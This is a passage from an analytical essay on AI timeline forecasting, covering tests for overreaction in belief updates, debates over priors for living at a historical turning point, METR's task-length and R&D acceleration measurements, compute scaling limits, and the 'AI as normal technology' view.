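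Their own calculations show how much a forecast can depend on the latest observation. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because the earlier figure implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

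The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position that month. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel's reasons included METR's report, three months of debates, and AI's progress in subjects such as mathematics where answers are easy to check.

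We can't tell whether Patel overreacted, because Patel had not said beforehand how likely such results were. A large revision was reasonable if Patel had thought AI was very unlikely to solve famous mathematical problems in 2026, but Carlsmith's warning applies if Patel had half expected it to.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people reconsidered their timelines after METR's report, though many sceptics remained. Their revisions don't confirm the report, because they were responses to it. Two weeks after Patel's essay, the researcher Ege Erdil still had a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent.

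### A test for too much movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test for overreaction that works even if nobody knows what the right forecast would have been. The test uses the principle, described earlier for betting and financial markets, that a rational forecaster's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls.

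Let *p* be today's probability and *q* the next one. Movement is the square of the change, (*q* − *p*)², and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster the average value of *q* is *p*. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen, the expected movement is

E(*q* − *p*)² = E(*q*²) − *p*².

The expected fall in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = E(*q*²) − *p*²,

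which is the same. The two sides therefore also match, on average, over any number of revisions.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 40 percent to 70, falls to 35, then rises to 65. The movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.3² + 0.35² + 0.3² = 0.3025. Uncertainty falls by 0.0125, from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The movement is about 24 times the fall in uncertainty.

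This one path proves nothing, because the two quantities need to match only on average. A rational forecaster could have received strong evidence for AGI, then strong evidence against it, then more evidence for it. Someone at 40 percent can have up to a 57 percent chance of moving to 70, if the only alternative is a fall to zero. The limits for the next two steps are 46 and 54 percent. Multiplying the three limits gives a rational forecaster up to a 14 percent chance of following exactly this path. A critic who checked enough forecasters would probably find a similar one.

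In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin calculated how extreme a single path must be to count as evidence. Under one of their bounds, if a forecaster starts at 50 percent, we can reject rationality at the usual 5 percent level only if total movement exceeds 2.69, which would take about 30 swings of 30 points each. A single path can't show underreaction, however little it moves, because a rational forecaster may have received little news.

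The test is much more powerful when it combines many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a personal habit. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very brief fluctuations.

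Augenblick and Rabin tested forecasts of politics and sport, not AI timelines. Their test needs repeated probabilities for the same event, so the AI 2027 authors' published medians would not be enough. Average dates would not be enough either, because to judge their swings we would need to know how uncertain the forecaster was each time. An average that swings between 2030 and 2040 might be reasonable for someone who thinks AGI could come at any time in the next two centuries, but not for someone who is sure it will come within 15 years.

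A large enough sample would also be hard to collect. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A revision of five percentage points adds 0.0025 to that total, so the test would need 1,200 revisions of that size. The test also assumes that forecasts are largely independent, but AI forecasters read the same reports and try the same models.

Even with enough data, the result could be misleading for a single event like AGI. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 5 percent to 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 50. The movement is 0.0425, but uncertainty has increased by 0.2025, so the test counts this as excess movement. Yet the forecaster may have been too slow to accept strong evidence that AGI was near. Over hundreds of unrelated events, a rational forecaster's rises like this one would be balanced by falls towards zero on other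 events. With AGI, everyone's probability may rise together, with no such falls to balance the rise before the event happens or the deadline passes.

Uncertainty can also increase for good reasons. A reader asked whether another year of data would make the AI Futures Project more certain about its dates. One of its forecasters replied that on average it should, but that they might become less certain if AGI came to look further away, because the probability would be spread over more years.

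Forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues and new laws would suit the test better than forecasts of AGI dates, because they cover many separate outcomes, most of which would be settled within a year or two.

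## Is it improbable in advance that we live at the turning point?

Forecasters who weigh the evidence correctly can still reach the wrong answer if they start from the wrong probability. Some critics of short AI timelines think the starting probability, or prior, of living at the turning point should be tiny because a person could have lived at so many other times.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

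In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer puts the age of the human species at about 250,000 years and supposes that it will last another 50,000. Someone who lives for 100 years sees only a tiny part of that span. DeBoer thinks it is a very bad assumption that this part includes the most important period, especially since people tend to overrate the importance of their own time. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans do not occupy a privileged place in the universe. DeBoer wants commentators to apply the same principle to history and assume that they live in an ordinary period unless they have extraordinary evidence that they don't.

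DeBoer gives a lifetime's share of human history as 0.33 percent, but 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033 percent, or 1 in 3,000. The correction makes the argument look ten times stronger. But either figure is the probability of living in the most important period only if that period was equally likely to fall in any century, and deBoer does not defend that assumption.

### Years, people or progress

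Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the right prior depends on the kind of event. Asteroids strike regardless of what people are doing, so the largest strike in human history was equally likely to come in any century. The greatest playwright is more likely to live when many people are alive, and new weapons and inventions are more likely to appear when technology is advancing quickly.

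| If events are spread evenly over | Example | Chance that it falls in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Largest asteroid strike | 0.03 percent |
| People | Greatest playwright | About 7 percent |
| Technological and economic progress | Most important invention so far | About 15 percent |

The 7 percent is the share of all the people ever born who are alive today. The 15 percent is harder to calculate. World output grew from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's life, so two thirds of the increase in all of history came in those few decades. Alexander thinks this exaggerates recent progress. A new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more grain than a farming revolution that raised it from 10 to 100, but the tractor is much less important.

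He therefore compares proportional growth, using logarithms. If output started at *Y* trillion dollars, the share of growth that came in deBoer's lifetime is

log(120/40) / log(120/*Y*).

Alexander puts this at about 20 percent. From a measure of productivity he gets about 15 percent, which he uses as his best guess.

Robin Hanson treats the singularity as a change in the economy as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so Alexander doubles 15 percent to estimate a 30 percent chance that another will come in our lifetime. Doubling gives the expected number of such changes, 0.3, not the probability of at least one. If the two chances are independent, that probability is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent.

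### How reliable is the 30 percent?

Alexander's 20 percent is correct only if *Y* is about 0.5, which means starting with an economy of half a trillion dollars. That is close to common estimates for the year 1500, so the calculation leaves out nearly all the growth before then, including the agricultural revolution, even though Alexander counts it as one of his two revolutions. If we start with five million people living on $1,000 a year each, *Y* is 0.005 and the share falls to 11 percent. Doubling that share gives 22 percent. The productivity figure is no more reliable, since Alexander estimated it by eye from a paper.

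The method also assumes that revolutions arrive at a steady rate as the economy grows, and two cases are too few to show this. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, which accounts for nearly half of all its doublings since the Stone Age, so we might have expected about one more revolution since then. None has come, but at the assumed rate there was about a 40 percent chance of that, so it does not refute Alexander. The true rate could still easily be several times lower or higher.

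In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer answered that by this reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. They did, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to. A prior of 20 or 30 percent implies that some lifetimes will contain a revolution, though most will not, and people in the 1810s were living through one.

DeBoer also argued that progress has slowed since about 1970. Between 1910 and 1960, most American homes gained plumbing, electricity and refrigerators, and infant mortality fell from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent. Between 1960 and 2010, infant mortality fell to 0.6 percent, and most household technology only got better at what it already did. This is a good objection to expecting smooth exponential growth to lead to a singularity. It has less force against Alexander, whose productivity figure already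 includes the slowdown. It also has less force against a revolution in Hanson's sense, which would break the existing trend, as the industrial revolution did after thousands of years of very slow growth.

Alexander's figures concern the largest event so far, or the next one of a given size. We cannot use them to judge whether the present will also outrank every later time. He points out that if the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all the people who had ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes. That does not make the chance of the world ending in our lifetimes 7 percent, because trillions of people may still be born.

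### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". People who agree usually have one of two reasons. Some think the risk of human extinction has been unusually high since the invention of nuclear weapons and will fall again if humanity survives the next few centuries. Others expect a technology, most likely AI, to let whoever controls it fix their values permanently, an outcome philosophers call value lock-in.

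In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill turned Parfit's remark into a claim he could assess. He defines the influence of a time as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them. He chose this definition to help people who care about the far future decide whether to give now or save. At 5 percent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense for them only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

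Influence in this sense depends on what a person knows as well as what they could change. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed humanity's whole future, but had no way of knowing it, would not count as influential. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have kept him out of politics, would count even if they did nothing.

MacAskill then asks whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live. His base-rate argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should regard themselves, before looking at any evidence, as a random pick from everyone who will ever exist. If there will be *n* people, the chance of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*. With 100 trillion people to come, the chance of being among the top million is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles other stars, the chance is far smaller.

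Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet people rightly believe the order they see. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the most influential time ever is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which suggests that nobody shuffled it. He thinks people who reach that conclusion are more likely to have made a mistake in their reasoning than to be right. They could be mistaken because present events are easier to notice than past or future ones, or because people who want action against extinction have a motive to overstate the danger.

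An earlier version, MacAskill's 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, gives a numerical example. Suppose people in the most influential century would certainly see signs of it, but people in one of every hundred other centuries would see equally convincing signs. MacAskill considers this assumption generous to the idea that we live in that century, given how momentous the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars must have seemed. The signs are then 100 times as likely in the most influential century as in any other, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. Raising a prior of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would require evidence about 10 million times as likely in the most influential century as in any other.

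Chronocentrism therefore weakens the case for a hinge, but the limit of 100 applies only to a general impression of living in momentous times. More specific evidence, such as a measured rapid rise in the abilities of machines, might have produced far fewer false alarms, because nobody in the Reformation could have had it.

MacAskill's second argument is inductive and does not depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, approved of torture and knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival. That person would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it directly on improving the far future. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the theory of nuclear winter. Growing knowledge has made people more influential over time. It will probably keep growing, so MacAskill expects later generations to be more influential than ours.

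He accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone, and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. After 10,000 years of even 2 percent annual growth, the economy would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be rare in the long run. If some technology determines the future, people are more likely to invent it while growth is fast.

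Based on these considerations, MacAskill estimated in 2019 that there was a 0.1 to 1 percent chance that this is the most influential century, a range he said "feels very made-up". Even the low end is 100 times his prior of 1 in 100,000. If general facts about growth and planets can justify an increase that large, it is hard to rule out a further increase based on detailed evidence about AI.

### Objections to the prior and to the trend

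Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill assesses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time, so if we knew his version to be true, we would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction this century.

The prior is much higher if the length of the future is uncertain. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew *N*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. When *N* is uncertain, the correct prior is E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* over the possibilities, rather than 1/E(*N*). Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000.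 MacAskill's figure for a future among the stars was 1 in a million trillion, more than ten trillion times smaller.

Mogensen's correction is right, but almost all of the added probability comes from futures that end soon, so it supports the claim that the present is dangerous more than the claim that people alive today will shape a civilisation lasting billions of years. MacAskill had explained in a 2020 addition to his post that he was assessing this second claim, because believers in a hinge expect a vast future if people act wisely now.

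Mogensen also finds the inductive argument unconvincing. MacAskill mainly compares the present with earlier times and says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, so he has shown that the present stands out from the past but not that influence has risen steadily. Calling later people more influential is also odd, because earlier people can affect everything that later people do. MacAskill avoids this difficulty only by leaving out investment, which he does not define clearly. He treats recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to treat shaping a society's values through religion as direct spending. If the good that people can do by investing has risen just as fast as influence, the rise in influence gives them no reason to save.

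The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different prior in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Extinction or value lock-in can happen only once, and either would prevent later turning points, so Ord thinks the prior should fall over time. Suppose an event has not happened in *n* periods and nobody knows its chance per period. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible chance as equally likely at the start, puts the probability that it happens in the next period at

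1 / (*n* + 2).

Ord slightly prefers a variant that gives 1/(2*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 4,000 with the variant. Ord would rather count lives than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with the variant.

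MacAskill replied that under Laplace's rule, the first person ever born should have been 50 percent sure of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they expected billions of successors. The rule's answer also changes if we start counting from the first farms or the first mammals. And if only three people ever lived, the rule would give a 75 percent chance that the most influential person ever was among them, when the chance must be 100 percent.

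The two philosophers disagree about the missing 25 percent, which makes sense for an event that may never happen but not for a ranking, which always has someone at the top. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones or when the future population is radically uncertain, and not for most rankings. He also objected that MacAskill's prior makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible, whatever the evidence. But he admitted that his own approach has a weakness, because Laplace's rule, counting in centuries, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that such an event would not have happened by now.

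Ord's prior is more suitable for the first arrival of AGI, which is an event rather than a ranking. Even then, the count should start when people began trying to build AGI, not when our species first appeared.

### What MacAskill thinks now

In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been comparing two ways of forecasting. People who use the outside view assume that the present resembles other times and that broad trends will continue, while people who use the inside view reason from the details of the case. He thought those using the inside view had better predicted the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

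This comparison is weak evidence because, as MacAskill said, he made it informally. He was also thinking of particular people in his own community, whom he may remember because they were right. He acknowledged that superforecasters generally did not share his new views.

MacAskill gave another reason that does not depend on anyone's record. Investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and that rise can happen only once. He therefore expects more progress towards AGI in the next five to ten years than in any other period of that length. That would make these years special in the history of AI, but not necessarily the most influential in all of history, and he did not say that they were.

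He has changed his AI timeline, but it is less clear whether he has abandoned his case against the claim that we live at the turning point. Forethought, the research group where he works, lists a January 2026 piece he wrote with Mia Taylor, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. The title suggests that he still distinguishes how soon AGI will come from how much people can do about it.

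### How much evidence should we demand?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tried to quantify the reaction that forecasts of transformative AI this century are "too wild". Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on which ancestors we count. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the future lasts billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

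Karnofsky thinks these figures leave out how early we live in any such future. If humanity will probably found a civilisation across the galaxy in the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. Karnofsky gave this century a 15 to 30 percent chance of being the most important in some sense. To get there from 1 in 1,000, he would need evidence about 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is a lot of evidence, but two independent signs, each 14 times as likely if the claim is true, would be enough to reach 15 percent. No plausible handful of such signs would supply the factor of 10 million that MacAskill asked for, so most of the dispute is about the prior.

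Karnofsky also warns against scepticism that no realistic evidence could overcome. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any rule that would reliably lead them to deny it. A sceptic could answer that the rule would be right in every other century. But someone who would call their century ordinary regardless of the evidence tells us no more than a forecaster who would call AGI near in any period.

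### The most influential time ever, or AGI within twenty years?

Most AI forecasters do not need to claim that the present outranks all other times. AGI could arrive in 2040 and still matter less than some later event, such as the settlement of other solar systems, which MacAskill lists as a possible future hinge. Let *A* mean that AGI arrives within twenty years and *H* that the present is the most influential time ever. The probability of both is

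P(*A* and *H*) = P(*A*) × P(*H* given *A*).

A low prior for *H* is compatible with a high probability of AGI. Someone can give *A* a 50 percent chance and think that, if AGI arrives, the chance of *H* is only 1 in 1,000, which makes the probability of both 1 in 2,000.

The two claims constrain each other only for people who think AGI would settle the long-run future as soon as it arrived. MacAskill uses this link against Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describe an AI that quickly becomes powerful enough to decide everything that follows. He argues that anyone who cannot believe we are living at the hinge of history must reject their account. But that person could still expect AGI just as soon and reject only the claim that it would have those consequences.

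Suppose someone insists that AGI would have these consequences and also gives *H* a probability of 1 in 100,000. They must then give AGI within twenty years a probability no higher than that. They would have effectively ruled out a technology by counting the centuries that may lie ahead, without checking what any computer can do. Ord found the same fault in MacAskill's prior when he applied it to extinction. This is a good reason to doubt either the prior or the supposed consequences of AGI.

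In 2021, Karnofsky estimated the probability of each step separately. He gave transformative AI about a two in three chance of arriving by 2100. If it did, he thought it at least 50 percent likely that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought it at least 50 percent likely that whatever replaced them could build a galaxy-wide civilisation that stayed stable for billions of years. Using the minimum figures, the chance of all three is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in six. A reader who finds the last two steps incredible does not yet have a reason to change the estimate for transformative AI arriving by 2100.

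DeBoer has since made a claim that is easier to test. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes deBoer's offer to bet Alexander that the economy will remain basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, output and wages. AGI could still arrive in 2035 if deBoer wins, but a loss would support the forecasters who expected rapid change, whatever share of human history a lifetime represents.

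## What evidence suggests that this period is unusual?

Measurements of AI progress could be stronger evidence for a turning point than a feeling of living in momentous times, because other people can check the methods behind them and look for alternative explanations.

### The length of task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is probably the best known of these measurements. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take over tasks that an AI model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

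1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes three quarters of nine-hour tasks and a quarter of 81-hour ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

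The long-run trend is much slower, but METR had seen a pace like this before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, which depend on the tasks and on where the trend starts:

| Start of trend | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

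A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the November figure suggests that progress has been fast since about 2024, not that it sped up again in 2026. Revising the tasks also shortened the two later estimates by about a fifth.

The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. By January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, which makes its horizon estimates less precise. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026 she had predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but after seeing the Opus 4.6 result she thought this was much too conservative. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours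 in November, which is close to her January forecast and makes it look better than she believed in March, although the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found the same contrast. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were all too fast or too slow by as much as one person typically differs from another. That error would not affect the doubling time because it is the same for every task. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it could have introduced an error that grows with task length, which would affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

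The same multiple of task length can also be a larger or smaller step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress from GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, to the models of early 2025, with one-hour horizons, look less impressive. It doesn't make the growth since then look less impressive, because that growth has been on longer tasks.

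METR's choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. A computer can check the answers to most of them, and developers can train models on similar problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. For the November update, METR added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

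Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Separately, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

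METR's second finding, which covers only Anthropic, is the estimate that led many forecasters to revise their timelines in October 2026. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They measured progress with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

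Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it could help other AI developers.

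The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has suggested a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Nobody credited AI assistants with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but it did in late 2025, by about as much. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, each company has sped up once, and neither speedup has to be explained by AI systems doing research.

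The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, and METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR mainly claims that AI explains why the faster pace has lasted, but its reasons are redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one large jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain Anthropic's public models but not its unreleased ones. This counts against a single jump, but not against nostalgebraist's version, in which Anthropic moved to a faster pace and stayed there.

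The next year of data should help show what caused the change. If it was a training method, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly where it is. If it was AI researchers, the pace should keep rising as they improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time.

### A surge that cannot last

Some of the inputs to recent AI progress cannot keep growing at recent rates. MacAskill relied on this when he said that investment in AI could rise from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. Benjamin Todd set out the argument in more detail in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). If AGI depends on computing power and research effort, it is most likely to arrive while these are growing quickly.

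Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that rate continued, one run would cost $1 trillion by about 2035 and more than today's annual world output by 2041.

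Physical limits may constrain AI scaling first. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined four of these limits: electricity, chip production, training data and delays inside the hardware. They concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

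Revenue helps to pay for this, and it has also grown at rates that must fall. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts leading AI companies' revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total grows, even if neither company speeds up. If revenue of about $30 billion in 2025 grew eightfold every year, it would exceed today's world output in 2029.

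A small example shows how a slowdown would affect a forecast. Suppose AGI requires up to a trillion times today's effective computing, and each of the twelve tenfold increases is equally likely to be the one that achieves it. Effective computing grows tenfold every year from 2027 to 2030, then tenfold every five years.

| Period | Tenfold steps | Chance that AGI arrives | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
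| 2027 to 2030 | 4 | 33 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 2031 to 2050 | 4 | 33 percent | 1.7 percent |

AGI is as likely to arrive during the four years of fast growth as during the twenty years after them. The median arrival date is the end of 2040, but if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, eight steps remain and the median moves to the end of 2050. Anyone who accepts this argument should be prepared to revise their forecast substantially in the early 2030s.

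The argument is a reason to give the near years more than their share of the probability, but it doesn't determine the total. With forty possible steps instead of twelve, the chance for 2027 to 2030 falls to 10 percent. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, used the same limit to argue for later dates in a 2025 interview with Patel. They pointed out that AI's abilities so far had required enormous increases in computing, and that there might not be room for enough further increases to produce the missing abilities.

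### From faster research to a fast takeoff

A slowdown in computing would matter less if AI took over the research that makes training more efficient, because better AI would do more of that research and so lead to further improvements in AI.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of its ability takes a year. It then does twice as much research in the same time. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. The endless series of doublings would fit into four years, as in hyperbolic growth. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, each takes longer than the one before.

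Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If research depends equally on labour and computing, and computing stays fixed, twice the labour produces only about 1.4 times the research. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it then takes 6 percent longer. The same assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore lead to a fast takeoff or a gradual slowdown, depending on how much computing limits research.

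Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping research if METR is right that overall progress has doubled in speed. That progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. If labour and computing matter equally, research labour must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy improvements sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times.

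Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is not strong support, since programmers in the 2025 study that found AI tools slowing them down thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may be no better at judging their effect. Thomas Kwa, who has tried to infer Anthropic's research speed from the amount of code it produces, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. Extra code may also be less valuable, for instance if researchers use it to test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

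The METR report made Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing is evidence against economists who thought that a shortage of computing would cancel out any increase in research labour, but computing could still become the limit later. Some improvements may also appear only in very large training runs, which faster thinking cannot replace. Davidson expects full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration stopped there.

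If reasoning training caused Anthropic's speed-up, then the speed-up is weaker evidence that AI supplies a lot of research labour. Davidson notes that it would then suggest that a given amount of research produces more progress than people thought. Those higher returns would also help a takeoff, but only once AI could do the research.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is mostly redacted. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", as Bot Mutiny reports.

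### The case for AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will probably resemble electricity or the internet, with large effects that arrive over decades. They reason that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate processes, and that speeding up the first does little to speed up the others. Before a hospital can rely on AI, for example, it has to learn where the AI fails by trying it on a small scale with real patients, which more computing power cannot make faster.

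They also distrust benchmarks. A system that passes a bar exam has done the part of legal work that is easiest to test, but lawyers spend most of their time on other things. METR's results on judgement tasks support this. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him.

Surveys of businesses and workers also fit their view. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that use is rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

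These figures are good evidence against an economic turning point in 2026. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because forecasters who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect AI to automate its own development before it changes other industries. The surveys also mainly count who uses AI, not how much work it does. A company whose staff use AI to summarise emails and one that gives most of its programming to AI both count as users.

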